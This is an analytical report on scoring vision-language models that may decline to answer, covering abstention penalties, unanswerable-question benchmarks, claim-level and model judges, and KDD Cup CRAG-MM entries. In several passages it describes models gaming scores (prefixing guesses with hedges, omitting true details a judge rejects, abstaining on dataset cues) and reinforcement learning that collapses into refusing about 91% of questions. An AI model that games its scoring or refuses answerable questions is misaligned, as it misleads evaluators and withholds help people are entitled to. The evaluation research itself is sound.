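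The exact penalty sometimes makes no difference to a ranking. If one model gives both more right answers and more wrong answers than another, the two tie when the penalty equals the extra right answers divided by the extra wrong ones. For GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.1 on WorldVQA, that is 3.5/7.4, or about 0.47, so GPT-5.1 is ahead at any penalty of 1 or more. But on VizWiz with IP-M3ID, Qwen3-VL is ahead of LLaVA-Mistral up to a penalty of about 6, and behind it at higher penalties. Publishing the shares of right, wrong and declined answers would let readers apply their own penalty, at least where the models' behaviour was not adapted to a different one.

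A single penalty for a whole test also treats all errors as equally harmful. A model loses as many points for misreading a medicine dose as for naming the wrong colour for a shirt. A scorer could set a separate penalty for each question, but would then have to judge how harmful errors on each would be, and two errors on the same question can also differ in how harmful they are.

Raising the penalty to be safe also makes a model answer fewer questions. At *c* = 100, CLIP-ViL with the selector declined 89% of the questions, although it would have averaged 70% accuracy if it had answered them all. A system that declines this often would be of little use to someone who can easily check an answer or ask a friend.

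A hedged reply, such as "It looks like 200 mg, but the label is blurred," might suit that person better, but the rule has no separate score for it. Zhang and colleagues counted any reply that gave a specific answer as an answer, however uncertain its wording, so a hedged error received the same penalty as a confident one.

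## Deciding which answers count as unsupported

A scorer can only penalise a speculative answer after labelling it an error. The scorer must mark the hedged reply about the blurred label as right, wrong or abstained, and at *c* = 10 that choice can change the score for the question by 11 points. Benchmark builders can use questions that cannot be answered from the image, check a reply claim by claim, or have a language model judge the whole reply. Each method mislabels some replies, and a heavier penalty increases the effect of those mistakes on the score.

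### Questions the image cannot answer

If the image does not contain the answer to a question, any specific answer is unsupported. The scorer only has to check whether the model abstained, so a lucky guess can't earn credit.

VizWiz, a dataset of questions from blind people, includes many that are labelled unanswerable. These labels come from annotators' votes, so some have more support than others. *From Knowing to Abstaining* (He and Chen, 2026) used 1,703 questions that at least seven of ten annotators had called unanswerable. For 393 of them, only seven or eight annotators had done so, which means a model that answers one of those questions may be right.

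Other researchers make unanswerable questions by altering answerable ones. UNK-VQA masks or copies objects in photographs, removes necessary details from questions, or adds too many. MM-UPD removes the right option from multiple-choice questions, supplies options that do not fit, or pairs questions with unrelated images.

These alterations can reveal whether a question is answerable. He and Chen trained a small classifier to separate answerable from unanswerable questions using only the text or only the image. On MM-UPD, the classifier reached 90.2% accuracy from the text alone, and 99.8% where the makers had removed the right option. On table questions from TUBench, a similar benchmark, it reached 99.7% from the image alone, because the makers had blanked out cells. A model could learn to abstain whenever it detects an empty cell, without using the question. On UNK-VQA, the text classifier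 reached 54.0%, no better than calling every question unanswerable.

He and Chen built their own benchmark, VAD-R, from unedited photographs to avoid such cues. One model wrote 30,386 questions with labels, and the researchers discarded those whose label a text classifier could easily predict. Another model, Qwen3.6-27B, checked the 4,066 remaining unanswerable questions against the photographs and accepted 926. The researchers added the same number of answerable questions. In 52% of the unanswerable ones the relevant detail is too small or unclear, and in 44% something hides it. The object is simply absent in fewer than 10%. (A question can have more than one of these labels.)

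On the finished test, neither the text classifier nor the image classifier did better than chance. The text result is partly due to the filtering, and a different classifier might still find cues. A human expert checked 100 test questions and found 93 labels correct, six wrong and one borderline.

Qwen3.6-27B was also one of the eleven models tested, and it judged answerability most accurately, at 91.3%. Every unanswerable question in the test had already passed a check by Qwen3.6-27B, so some of its lead may come from repeating its earlier judgements.

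### F1 when abstaining is the positive class

In the F1 scores described so far, a positive was an answer or option the model gave. On tests with unanswerable questions, researchers often make abstaining the positive class instead, which changes what true positives, false positives and false negatives mean.

| Question | Model abstains | Model answers |
|---|---|---|
| Unanswerable | True positive | False negative |
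| Answerable | False positive (an unnecessary refusal) | Not in the formula, even if the answer is wrong |

The VAD-R test has 150 questions of each kind. When He and Chen gave Qwen3.6-27B only the photograph and the question, it abstained on 35 of the unanswerable questions and on none of the answerable ones (though it recognised nearly all the unanswerable ones when asked about answerability directly). Its precision was 1 and its recall 0.23, so

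F1 = 2 × 35 / (2 × 35 + 0 + 115) = 0.38

This score does not penalise false answers to answerable questions. A model that calls a red bus green loses no points, because it was right to attempt an answer.

It also has the same high floor as POPE, since a model that refuses every question on a balanced test has an F1 of 0.67. He and Chen's results on the 974 geometry questions in TUBench, half of them unanswerable, show how misleading this can be. LLaVA-1.5-7B had an F1 of 63.9% and GPT-4o only 19.5%. The published figures imply that LLaVA refused about 827 questions, about 420 of them correctly, which is close to chance. GPT-4o missed most of the unanswerable questions, but its refusals were much more reliable, with about 53 of roughly 56 correct.

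The F/2 threshold derived earlier now applies to refusals. If a model's best achievable F1 is 0.6, refusing raises its expected score whenever a question is more than 30% likely to be unanswerable. The score therefore encourages speculative refusals, including on many questions the model could probably have answered.

Some researchers use the opposite labels. Saadat, Aziz and colleagues (2025) wrote 1,500 questions for *VisionTrap* about surreal, hybrid and fictional subjects, such as what a mechanical horse consumes. They treat these questions as having no right answer, although people might accept an answer from mythology to "How does Zeus generate electricity?" In their scheme, a false positive is a wrong answer, a true negative is a justified abstention, and a false negative is an unnecessary abstention.

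Whether abstaining or answering is the positive class can reverse a result. Without answer options, LLaVA abstained on about 97% of both the *VisionTrap* questions and 1,000 ordinary answerable questions. Its F1 over both sets would be 0.74 with abstaining as the positive class, but at most 0.05 with answering as the positive class. Readers cannot tell which F1 a paper has reported unless it names the positive class.

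### Pairing each question with an unanswerable twin

MM-UPD deals with indiscriminate refusal by pairing each solvable question with an unsolvable version of it. A model passes a pair only if it answers the solvable version correctly and declines to answer the unsolvable one, so a model that always refuses or always answers scores zero. Hasanov, Renzulli and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dr. No* that the pairing lets researchers measure whether a method that increases abstention also preserves correct answers.

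Averaging the two success rates measures something different from counting the pairs a model passes. Suppose a model answers both versions in 50 of 100 pairs, refuses both in the other 50, and is correct on every solvable question it answers. It has answered half the solvable questions correctly and declined half the unsolvable ones, so the harmonic mean of the two rates is 50%. But it has passed no pairs, because it never answered the solvable version and declined the unsolvable one in the same pair.

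LLaVA correctly answered only about 4% of the answerable TUBench geometry questions, so it could have passed at most about 4% of pairs if the questions had been paired this way. GPT-4o declined about 11% of the unanswerable ones, so its limit would have been about 11%. Both limits are low, but their order is the reverse of the F1 ranking. Pairing does not remove cues such as a missing option, so a model can still use them to tell the two versions apart.

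Tripathi (2026), in *VB*, photographed each scene twice with one physical change between the photographs, such as moving an object that blocked a room number. The answer to "Is the room number clearly visible in this photo?" is "no" for one photograph and "yes" for the other. A reworded question also reverses the answer. Six of nine models handled a change in the wording better than a change in the photograph.

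A correct answer in *VB* scores the model's stated confidence, a wrong one scores 0 and an abstention scores 0.25. This gives a model no reason to abstain on the main test, where the right label is always yes or no, because the more likely label has at least a 50% chance of being right. If the model's stated confidence matches that chance, answering at 50% scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 on average, the same as abstaining, and answering at any higher confidence scores more. Since a wrong answer scores 0 at any stated confidence, a model would score best by always stating 100% confidence.

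### Checking free text claim by claim

Most replies to ordinary users contain several claims, some of which may be true and others false. CHAIR, the 2018 caption measure described earlier, checks only the objects mentioned, not their colours, numbers or positions.

FaithScore, which Jing, Li and colleagues (2023) introduced in *FAITHSCORE*, also covers these. ChatGPT first picks out the parts of a reply that describe the image, leaving aside advice and interpretation. It splits them into small claims, such as "there is a man" or "the car is yellow". A VLM checks each claim against the image, and the score is the share of claims it accepts. FaithScore had a correlation of 0.48 with human ratings of two models' replies, compared with 0.17 for CHAIR.

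The best checking model matched human judgments on 85% of 1,380 claims. If it errs equally often on true and false claims, a reply with no errors would score 0.85 on average and one with only errors would score 0.15, so a real difference of ten points between two models would appear as seven. The checker was LLaVA-1.5, which also came first among the six models that Jing and colleagues ranked. It may have marked its own errors as correct more often than those of other models.

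The ranking also depends on the unit researchers count. Scored on single claims, mPLUG-Owl got 0.72, behind LLaVA (0.84) and InstructBLIP (0.81). Scored on the share of descriptive sentence parts without any error, it got 0.73, ahead of LLaVA (0.70) and InstructBLIP (0.72). A single false claim makes the whole part count as wrong, so errors close together lower the second score less than errors spread through a reply.

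Like CHAIR, neither version penalises omissions, so short answers have an advantage. InstructBLIP's score fell from 0.895 for answers that named one object to 0.662 for those that named ten. Jing and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest reporting average reply length beside the score. Length is a weak substitute for measuring omissions, because a long reply can be repetitive or full of trivial detail.

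A better remedy is to also score coverage, meaning recall. Suppose a picture contains ten relevant objects. One model names three, all correctly, and another names ten, eight of which are in the picture.

| Model | Precision | Coverage of the objects | F1 | Points at *c* = 1 | Points at *c* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names three, all correct | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.46 | 3 | 3 |
| Names ten, eight correct | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 6 | 2 |

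Precision alone favours the shorter reply. F1 and a light penalty favour the longer one, and a penalty of 3 reverses the order again.

The scorer still has to decide which facts are relevant. A reply about the colour of a wave need not mention every boat. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Contextualized Evaluation of Vision Language Models through Dynamic, Multi-turn Interactions*, argue against demanding that a brief caption include everything. In their method, an automated examiner asks about different parts of the image over several turns, and its questions determine what the model should cover.

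### Helpfulness and truthfulness in PROVE

PROVE, a benchmark from 2025, measures coverage against a reference answer to each question. In *Trust but Verify*, Prabhu, Purushwalkam and colleagues built PROVE from 5,000 photographs with detailed human descriptions, and turned the descriptions into lists of objects, attributes and relations. A language model then wrote questions and answers, along with short programs to check them against these lists. The researchers kept about 10,600 questions that passed this and other checks.

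They also break each reply into such facts. Helpfulness is the share of the reference answer's facts that the reply contains, excluding facts already in the question. Truthfulness is the share of the reply's facts that match either the description or, according to a separate model, the photograph. The table shows five of the 12 models they tested.

| Model | Helpfulness | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|
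| GPT-4o | 57.9 | 85.7 |
| InternVL2-26B | 54.6 | 82.2 |
| InternVL2-2B | 52.2 | 83.7 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 50.5 | 87.3 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 45.7 | 82.8 |

In Prabhu and colleagues' results, improving helpfulness did not reliably improve truthfulness. They make the stronger claim that there is a trade-off, in which more helpful models tend to be less truthful. Some pairs fit this description, such as InternVL2-26B and LLaVA-1.5-7B. But the correlation between the two scores across all 12 models was 0.1, and a general trade-off would make it clearly negative.

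The comparison between GPT-4o and LLaVA-1.5-7B is more informative because it separates two kinds of question. On specific questions, such as the colour of a bicycle, GPT-4o was 7.1 points more helpful and 1.0 point less truthful than LLaVA-1.5-7B. On requests for a description, it was 7.9 points more helpful and 2.6 points less truthful. The truthfulness gap was larger for descriptions, which leave more room for extra detail.

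These differences are small compared with the error in the measure. Truthfulness scores averaged 11% higher than human ratings, mainly because the model that checked the photograph accepted false claims. Without that check, they were 15% lower than human ratings, because even a detailed description leaves things out. The ranking may still be right if the bias is similar for every model tested, but the bias would need to be checked for each one.

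### A language model as judge

A judge can label a whole reply without splitting it into claims. The graders for SimpleQA, and for the VQA benchmarks that copied its score, label each reply correct, wrong or missing. When wrong replies carry a fixed penalty, how much a grading mistake changes the score depends on which labels the judge confuses.

| The reply is really | The judge marks it | Effect on the score |
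|---|---|---|
| Correct | Missing | −1 |
| Correct | Wrong | −(1 + *c*) |
| Missing | Wrong | −*c* |
| Wrong | Missing | +*c* |
| Wrong | Correct | +(1 + *c*) |

At *c* = 10, marking a correct reply as wrong lowers the score 11 times as much as marking it as missing. To estimate the error in a penalised score, researchers therefore need to know how often a judge makes each of these mistakes, not just its overall error rate.

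Judges can err because they have too little information about the image. Prabhu and colleagues cite an example from an existing benchmark in which a model was asked how many people were in the image and answered four, two adults and two children. The reference information gave only the total. GPT-4, as the judge, accepted the number but marked the correct extra detail as false and scored the answer one out of five. A model would score higher under such a judge if it left out true details that are missing from the reference.

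Prabhu and colleagues also compared three language-model judges with people who rated the replies of four VLMs. The judges' correlations with human ratings were between 0.41 and 0.58 for helpfulness, but only between 0.20 and 0.32 for truthfulness, the quality a penalty depends on. PROVE's own measures reached 0.81 for helpfulness and 0.57 for truthfulness. Li, Wang and colleagues found correlations between −0.02 and 0.33 when they compared a GPT-4-based grader with human counts of hallucinations for four models. These correlations are not error rates for three-way sorting, because a judge could rank replies in nearly the same order as people and still put the boundary between right and wrong in a different place.

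Even people find hedged replies hard to label. Suppose the dose in the blurred photograph is really 100 mg and the model replies, "It looks like 200 mg." This reply incurs the full penalty under Zhang and colleagues' strict rule, which treats it as an ordinary answer, but no penalty under Mickus and colleagues' lenient rule, which leaves such wording unmarked. A model could therefore avoid penalties under the lenient rule by putting "it looks like" before every guess, while under the strict rule warning the user would not improve its score. A separate label for hedged answers, with a smaller reward and a smaller penalty, would avoid both problems, but the scorer would have to set those two extra values.

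An agreed marker makes abstentions easier to recognise. Saadat and colleagues told models to reply with the number 5 if they thought a question had no definite answer. They had noticed that models often reached this conclusion in their reasoning but then gave a confident answer. However, the instruction is also a hint that abstaining is allowed. He and Chen leave this hint out of VAD-R to test whether models abstain unprompted, so they need a judge, again Qwen3.6-27B, to decide which replies are abstentions.

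A model can also abstain but give the wrong reason, and a scorer who checks only for abstention would miss the error. He and Chen tested a method that predicts whether a question is unanswerable and, if so, makes the model begin its reply with "Sorry, this question is unanswerable, because". A small Qwen model using this method chose correctly between answering and abstaining on 81.3% of the VAD-R test, but only 26.0% of its replies were right when the judge also required a correct answer or a correct explanation of what was missing. The unmodified model scored 30.0% on that stricter measure.

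### How penalties magnify label errors

Suppose a model answers every question correctly, but the scorer marks a share *e* of its answers wrong. Its average score is

(1 − *e*) − *e* × *c* = 1 − *e*(1 + *c*)

With *c* = 100 and 1% of right answers marked wrong, a perfect model scores 0.99 − 1.00 = −0.01, which is lower than the score of a model that never answers.

| Penalty *c* | Perfect model's score with 1% of its answers marked wrong | Share of wrong marks that brings it to zero |
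|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 50% |
| 3 | 0.96 | 25% |
| 10 | 0.89 | 9.1% |
| 100 | −0.01 | 0.99% |

Few automatic labels are accurate enough for the heaviest penalties. If FaithScore's checker rejects 15% of true claims, a penalty above about 5.7 per rejected claim would give an entirely truthful reply a negative score. PROVE's judges and graders would need a similar check before anyone used them to impose large penalties.

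Label errors also raise the confidence a model needs to justify answering. A model with probability *p* of being right has a *p*(1 − *e*) chance of credit, so the answering threshold is *c* / ((1 + *c*)(1 − *e*)). At *c* = 10 and *e* = 5%, the threshold rises from 90.9% to 95.7%. At *c* = 100 and *e* = 1%, it exceeds 100%, so answering lowers the expected score even when the model is certain.

SIP-F1 limits the damage because no answer can score below zero, but a single mistake in the key can still lower a score by most of a point. As noted for SPM-Bench, a key that omits one of three right options lowers a perfect answer from 1.00 to 0.24. The opposite mistake has a smaller effect. If only A and B are right and the key wrongly includes C, a model that selects A and B falls to 0.48. Plain F1 would give 0.80 in both cases. SIP-F1 is therefore more sensitive to right options missing from the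 key than to wrong ones included in it, so key writers should check for missing options first.

Label errors do not always change a ranking, even at *c* = 100. The manual check by Whitehead and colleagues did not change the order of the 12 combinations of VQA model and abstention method. About 93% of the penalised answers were wrong. In the rest, the human answers were incomplete, the model had used a synonym or given part of the right answer, or the two differed only because one was singular and the other plural. Treating these cases as abstentions raised the score of CLIP-ViL with its selector from 8.7 to 9.3.

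Correcting the unfair penalties left the ranking unchanged partly because they were rare. The published percentages imply that six of the 47 penalties on CLIP-ViL with its selector were unfair, out of roughly 12,000 answers. That is about 0.05% of answers, far below the 0.99% that would bring a perfect model's score to zero. The different abstention methods also tended to receive the same unfair penalties, so correcting these moved their scores in the same direction.

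The check covered only answers marked wrong, so any false answer that matched a human annotator's answer kept its credit. The check also suggests that unfair penalties make up a larger share of all penalties as systems improve. When CLIP-ViL used its own probability to decide whether to abstain, about four of its 76 penalties (5%) were unfair. With the more accurate selector, the share was 13%, because there were fewer real mistakes to penalise.

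## What happens when systems are tuned to a penalised score

In 2025, Meta ran a competition that ranked VQA systems by a score that subtracted 1 point for each wrong answer. The entrants knew the rule in advance and built their systems around it, so the results show how developers respond when a wrong answer scores lower than no answer.

### The CRAG-MM competition

The benchmark behind the competition, described in *CRAG-MM* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025), has about 6,500 single questions and 2,000 conversations. About 79% of its images are first-person photographs, most of them taken with Ray-Ban Meta smart glasses. The object in question is often small or off-centre, and the researchers asked for 15% of these photographs to be dark, blurred, cut off, obstructed or rotated. Typical questions include what a sofa costs online and whether a dryer would work in Europe. Most questions need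 facts from outside the image, so systems could search a supplied database of images and, in two of the three tasks, a collection of web pages.

The score, called truthfulness, is the average of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a missing one and −1 for an incorrect one. Answering therefore raises the expected score whenever confidence is above 50%. In conversations, declining could also lower the score, because two wrong or declined turns in a row ended the conversation and the remaining turns scored 0.

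The competition was part of KDD Cup 2025, an annual data-mining contest, and attracted about 1,000 participants and 5,000 submissions. Entrants had to use Llama models small enough to run in 48 GB of graphics memory. An automated judge produced the leaderboard, and people then graded the leading teams' replies, giving half a point for useful answers with minor, harmless errors. The human grading changed some rankings. *Solution for Meta KDD Cup'25* (2025) describes a system that came first in the conversation task under the automated judge and second under the human graders.

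### Rescoring the results

The table gives results on the single questions, in percent except for the F-score. The last two columns show the same answers scored with a penalty of 3 and with the SimpleQA F-score.

| System | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Score at *c* = 1 | Score at *c* = 3 | F-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple baseline (Llama 3.2 11B with search) | 35.3 | 43.9 | 20.8 | −8.6 | −96.4 | 0.39 |
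| A winning team, same base model | 29.3 | 9.6 | 61.2 | 19.7 | 0.5 | 0.42 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 with search | 45.7 | 48.5 | 5.8 | −2.8 | −99.8 | 0.47 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 58.2 | 38.7 | 3.1 | 19.5 | −57.9 | 0.59 |
| GPT-5 with search | 62.7 | 30.5 | 6.8 | 32.2 | −28.8 | 0.65 |

The team's figures come from a private test set that included two subject areas absent from the public set, which was used for all the other figures. The three commercial systems also used larger models and their own search engines. Small differences between rows therefore mean little, but the team's share of wrong answers is far below any other system's.

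GPT-5 is well ahead at the competition's own penalty. Its rate of correct answers was 33.4 percentage points higher than the team's and its rate of wrong answers was 20.9 points higher, so the two tie at a penalty of about 1.6 (33.4/20.9). The team leads at higher penalties, but above about 3 it would have scored higher by declining every question.

The team and the baseline have nearly the same F-score, although the baseline gave more than four times as many wrong answers. Claude Sonnet 4 has a higher F-score than the team, although it answered almost half the questions wrongly. A team that tuned its system to the F-score would have had little reason to decline to answer so often, because at an F-score of 0.42, a guess improves the expected score if it has more than a 21% chance of being right.

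The downside of declining to answer was clearer in the conversations. The rule about failed turns ended 65.9% of the winning team's conversations early, compared with 26.9% of GPT-5's.

### Two drafts and a verifier

Team CRUISE came third in Task 1, which allowed only the image database. Its system checked each answer after writing it, as Chen, Wongso and colleagues (2025) describe in *Multi-Stage Verification-Centric Framework for Mitigating Hallucination in Multi-Modal RAG*. A Llama model drafted one answer with the retrieved text and another without it. The same model then judged whether the drafts agreed and, in a separate step, rated the first draft from 0 to 1. The system gave the first draft as its answer only if the two agreed and the rating was at least 0.9, or 1 if the search had found nothing usable. Otherwise it replied "I don't know".

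Chen, Wongso and colleagues justify these cut-offs by the heavy penalty for hallucinations. But a penalty of 1 requires only 50% confidence, and a cut-off of 0.9 would suit a penalty of 9 if the ratings were accurate probabilities. They may not have been, since the verifier's instructions describe 0.5 as low confidence with significant uncertainty rather than an even chance, and a small model's rating of 0.9 may correspond to a much lower chance of being right. The team set the cut-offs by trial and published no results for other values, so it is unclear whether a lower one would have scored better.

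The published percentages fit a local test of 104 questions. On that assumption, the counts were as follows.

| Version | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 26 | 62 | 16 | −34.6 |
| Simple search | 29 | 65 | 10 | −34.6 |
| Agreement check without the verifier | 5 | 0 | 99 | 4.8 |
| Full system | 15 | 3 | 86 | 11.5 |

The full system declined 83% of the questions. It gave 14 fewer correct answers than the version with simple search but also 62 fewer wrong ones, a large net gain at a penalty of 1. It answered only 18 questions and got 15 right, so the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy when answering is wide, from about 61% to 94%.

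### Reading the model's internal states

Another team, y3h2, finished fifth without retraining its Llama model or using any search. *Ensembling Multiple Hallucination Detectors Trained on VLLM Internal Representations* (Nakamizo, Miyazato and colleagues, 2025) describes the team's method. They recorded the model's internal activity as it wrote each answer, trained 65 small classifiers to predict from that activity whether the answer was right, and averaged the classifiers' estimates. If the average was 0.65 or below, the system replied "I don't know". They chose 0.65 because it gave the highest truthfulness score on the public test set.

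They also tried having the model judge whether the question was answerable, and having it decline when the probability of the words it generated was low. The figures are percentages of the single questions.

| Method | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 20.7 | 73.5 | 5.8 | −52.8 |
| Model judges answerability | 8.0 | 11.8 | 80.2 | −3.9 |
| Word probability | 6.4 | 8.4 | 85.3 | −2.0 |
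| Internal states | 8.2 | 4.5 | 87.3 | 3.6 |

The last two methods answered similar numbers of questions, but the answers that passed the internal-state filter were right 65% of the time, compared with 43% for word probability. The filter therefore used information about correctness that the word probabilities did not capture. The Task 1 score on the private test set was also 3.6, so choosing the cut-off on the public set had not noticeably inflated the public score.

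Still, a system that declined every question would have scored 0, only 3.6 points less. A perfect filter on the same answers would have scored 20.7.

### Training models to decline

The teams above left their models' weights alone and filtered the answers. Team db3 trained its model to decline, and came second in the two single-question tasks and first in the conversation task. Xia, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *DB3 Team's Solution For Meta KDD Cup' 25*, first sorted the training questions by whether their system could answer them correctly, then used three kinds of training:

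- In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to copy the reference answer to questions it could answer and "I don't know" to the rest.
- In preference training, it learned from pairs of replies. A correct answer was better than declining, and declining was better than a wrong answer.
- In reinforcement learning, it earned *k* points for a correct answer, 0 for declining and −1 for a wrong one.

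With that reward, answering is worthwhile when confidence is above 1/(1 + *k*). A *k* of 1 gives the competition's 50% threshold, and a *k* of 2 would lower it to 33%.

Xia and colleagues do not report how each kind of training changed the shares of correct, wrong and declined answers, so the ranking cannot show how much the refusal training contributed. Their only published ablation concerns search queries. A Llama model trained to replace phrases such as "this car" with the car's name, which helps a text search, raised the share of questions the system could potentially answer from about 33% to 44%.

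They describe the refusal training as "highly unstable", so they saved many versions of the model and tried combining them, for example by taking the answer that most versions gave. Another option was to decline every question in a subject area where no version scored above zero. Searching many combinations produced large gains on their own validation questions, but these gains disappeared on the leaderboard, so they submitted a simpler combination. They also picked the local judge that best matched the online scores, and it was stricter than human graders. Some of their training depended on that judge's labels, so the model may have learned to avoid answers that a person would have accepted.

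Zhang, Qi and colleagues (2025), who won Task 1, published much fuller results in *A Curriculum Learning Approach to Reinforcement Learning*. They started with the same Llama 3.2 11B model, trained it on answers and reasoning from GPT-4.1, and then applied reinforcement learning with rewards of 1, 0 and −1. The table gives percentages on their local test of roughly 580 single questions.

| Version | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Score |
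|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 19.7 | 71.8 | 8.5 | −52.0 |
| Trained on GPT-4.1's answers | 26.2 | 50.1 | 23.7 | −23.8 |
| Reinforcement learning, without a curriculum | 5.9 | 3.2 | 90.9 | 2.7 |
| Reinforcement learning, easy questions first | 19.0 | 9.7 | 71.3 | 9.3 |
| The same, with web search | 28.2 | 13.1 | 58.7 | 15.1 |

Without a curriculum, reinforcement learning produced a model that declined 91% of the questions, which the team calls a "reward black hole". The reward favours this because a model that gets 26% right and 50% wrong loses points overall by answering, while declining every question scores zero. The model can score higher than that only by learning which questions it can answer.

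The training method makes that harder to learn. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the model writes several replies to each question, and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely. *TruthRL* (2025), which applied the three-valued reward to text models, gives the example of two replies to a question, one declining to answer and one wrong. A reward that separates only right from wrong gives both the same score, so the model learns nothing from the pair. Under the three-valued reward, declining earns 0 and the wrong answer earns −1. The average is −0.5, so training makes declining more likely. If a model rarely answers hard questions correctly, most of its groups of replies to them will look like this one. *KARL* (2026) points out that once every reply in a group declines, all the rewards are equal and learning stops.

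Zhang, Qi and colleagues avoided this by training in three stages. The first used about 1,300 questions that GPT-4.1 had answered correctly, on which their own model was more likely to produce a right answer and be rewarded for it. The second mixed easy and hard questions equally, and the third used two hard questions for every easy one, which is close to the competition's mix. After the first stage, the version with web search got 34.9% of questions right and 59.5% wrong. The second stage reduced wrong answers to 30.2% and lowered correct ones by only 1.1 points. The third reduced wrong answers to 13.1%, but correct ones fell by another 5.6 points.

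On the official Task 1 test, the system answered 18.1% of the questions correctly and 10.8% incorrectly, and declined 71.1%, for a score of 7.3. According to the team, every other competitor on that leaderboard declined more than 80% of the questions.

### Instructions, steering and decoding

Researchers have also tried to make VLMs abstain without retraining them, most simply by giving them a stronger instruction. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) compared a standard instruction about abstaining with a much more forceful one. With the forceful version, Claude Sonnet 4.5 handled 41.7% of the unanswerable questions correctly instead of 1.2%, while its accuracy on answerable ones fell only from 60.7% to 59.7%. GPT-5 rose from 4.9% to 37.2% on unanswerable questions but lost 6.5 points on answerable ones.

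An older open model responded much less selectively. When Hasanov and colleagues told LLaVA-1.6 to refuse if the evidence was insufficient, it declined 93.8% of the unanswerable questions in UNK-VQA, up from 33.2%. But it answered only 6.1% of the answerable ones correctly, down from 37.5%.

Their own method, Dr. No, changes the model's internal activity directly. A separate network, called a sparse autoencoder, breaks that activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. The researchers identified features that were more active when the model correctly abstained and others that were more active when it answered correctly. While the model read a new question, they strengthened the first group and weakened the second. On UNK-VQA, correct abstentions rose from 33.2% to 50.3% and correct answers fell from 37.5% to 31.5%.

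The benefit depended on why a question was unanswerable. The table shows the share of MM-UPD's question pairs that the model passed.

| Method | Right option missing | Options don't fit the question | Image doesn't fit the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 24.6% | 37.2% | 53.4% |
| Instruction to abstain | 37.7% | 50.5% | 52.3% |
| Steering | 30.2% | 45.5% | 57.6% |
| Instruction and steering | 39.5% | 55.5% | 52.5% |

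Steering alone beat the instruction only when the image and question did not match. When the right option was missing, declining to answer if the model's word probabilities were low worked better than steering, passing 41.3% of pairs. Hasanov and colleagues suggest that the model may still recognise the correct answer here, so it has to notice that the option is absent rather than that the image is uninformative.

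Zhang, Jin and colleagues used contrastive decoding to change how the model chooses each word. This method compares a word's probability when the model has the image with its probability when the image is distorted or missing, and favours words that the image makes more likely. It can reduce errors, but it also suppresses abstention. A standard version abstained only three times in 21,816 replies from nine models about photographs of dishes.

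Adding an instruction to abstain to both sides of the comparison doesn't fully solve this, because the subtraction removes part of the instruction's effect. The researchers therefore calculate a word's score as

*G* + α(*I* − *R*)

Here *G* is the log probability with the image and the instruction, *I* is the log probability with the image alone, and *R* is the log probability with the distorted or missing image and no instruction. The number α sets the strength of the comparison, and changing it does not change the effect of the instruction in *G*.

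The results for IP-M3ID, the version that uses a missing image, differ between the two tests. On the dishes, Qwen2.5-VL's correct answers rose from 30.4% to 42.2% and its wrong answers fell from 69.6% to 34.5%. On VizWiz, LLaVA-Mistral declined 90% of the unanswerable questions, up from 25%, but its credit for correct answers fell from 19.4% to 10.7%. Only 43% of its refusals were on unanswerable questions. Refusing at random would have achieved 32%, the share of all questions that were unanswerable. Qwen3-VL was more selective, at 59%, but its credit also fell, from 37.5% to 27.6%.

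### Limiting the loss of correct answers

Average accuracy can hide how many correct answers an abstention method removes, because the method may also correct some old mistakes. Zhang (2026), in *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers*, counted these losses and corrections separately. All the methods started from the same version of Qwen2.5-VL-3B, already trained to answer multiple-choice questions. The test contained 5,626 answerable questions and 5,052 unanswerable ones from MM-UPD.

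Zhang's method, ReFrain, uses a small classifier to estimate how likely a question is to be answerable, based on the model's probabilities for the first word of its answer. If the estimate is below a cut-off, the system replaces the answer with "none of the above". The cut-off is set using a separate set of images, so that the system loses no more than a chosen share of the correct answers on them.

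| Method | Correct answers lost | Wrong answers corrected | Correct abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | – | 54.6% |
| ReFrain, no losses allowed | 0 | 0 | 61.9% |
| ReFrain, 0.5% losses allowed | 8 | 0 | 74.1% |
| Same classifier, default cut-off | 298 | 0 | 92.2% |
| CLIP-UP (adds a measure of image-text match) | 62 | 41 | 64.7% |
| Ordinary training to refuse | 140 | 33 | 87.5% |

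CLIP-UP lost 62 correct answers, a loss obscured by its overall accuracy on answerable questions, which was only 0.37 points below the starting model's. ReFrain lost far fewer correct answers and still abstained correctly more often than CLIP-UP.

At a penalty of 1, the default cut-off would score higher on this test than the 0.5% setting. It lost 290 more correct answers but stopped about 915 more false answers to unanswerable questions. If unanswerable questions made up less than about 22% of the total, the default cut-off would score lower (ignoring any wrong answers it stopped on answerable questions).

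On a second test with new images, ordinary refusal training did better than ReFrain. It lost four correct answers, corrected five wrong ones and abstained correctly on about 71% of the unanswerable questions. ReFrain at the 0.5% setting lost no correct answers and abstained correctly on 66%. ReFrain's advantage on the first test may not hold on all tests.

These questions also offered "none of the above" as an option, so the results may not apply to models that have to abstain unprompted. ReFrain may also rely partly on the cues that He and Chen found in the wording of MM-UPD's questions.

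### Better choices or fewer answers

A system can improve its penalised score without learning anything about its mistakes. At a penalty of 1, the score is

share of questions answered × (2 × accuracy on those answers − 1)

If fewer than half the answers are right, the expression in brackets is negative, and declining questions at random raises the score towards zero but cannot make it positive.

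One of Wang and colleagues' baselines improved its score mostly by answering fewer questions. Without search, Llama 3.2 90B got 28.2% of the single questions right and 32.8% wrong. When the researchers added results from the image database, it got 13.5% right and 15.6% wrong. Its truthfulness score rose from −4.6 to −2.1, but 46% of the answers it gave were right both times.

Random declining removes the same proportion of right and wrong answers, which gives a simple standard for comparing other systems.

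| Change | Fall in correct answers | Fall in wrong answers | Accuracy when answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 90B, image search added | 52% | 52% | 46% → 46% |
| Task 1 winner, reinforcement learning without a curriculum | 77% | 94% | 34% → 65% |
| Task 1 winner, first to third stage of the curriculum | 19% | 78% | 37% → 68% |
| CRUISE, simple search to full system | 48% | 95% | 31% → 83% |
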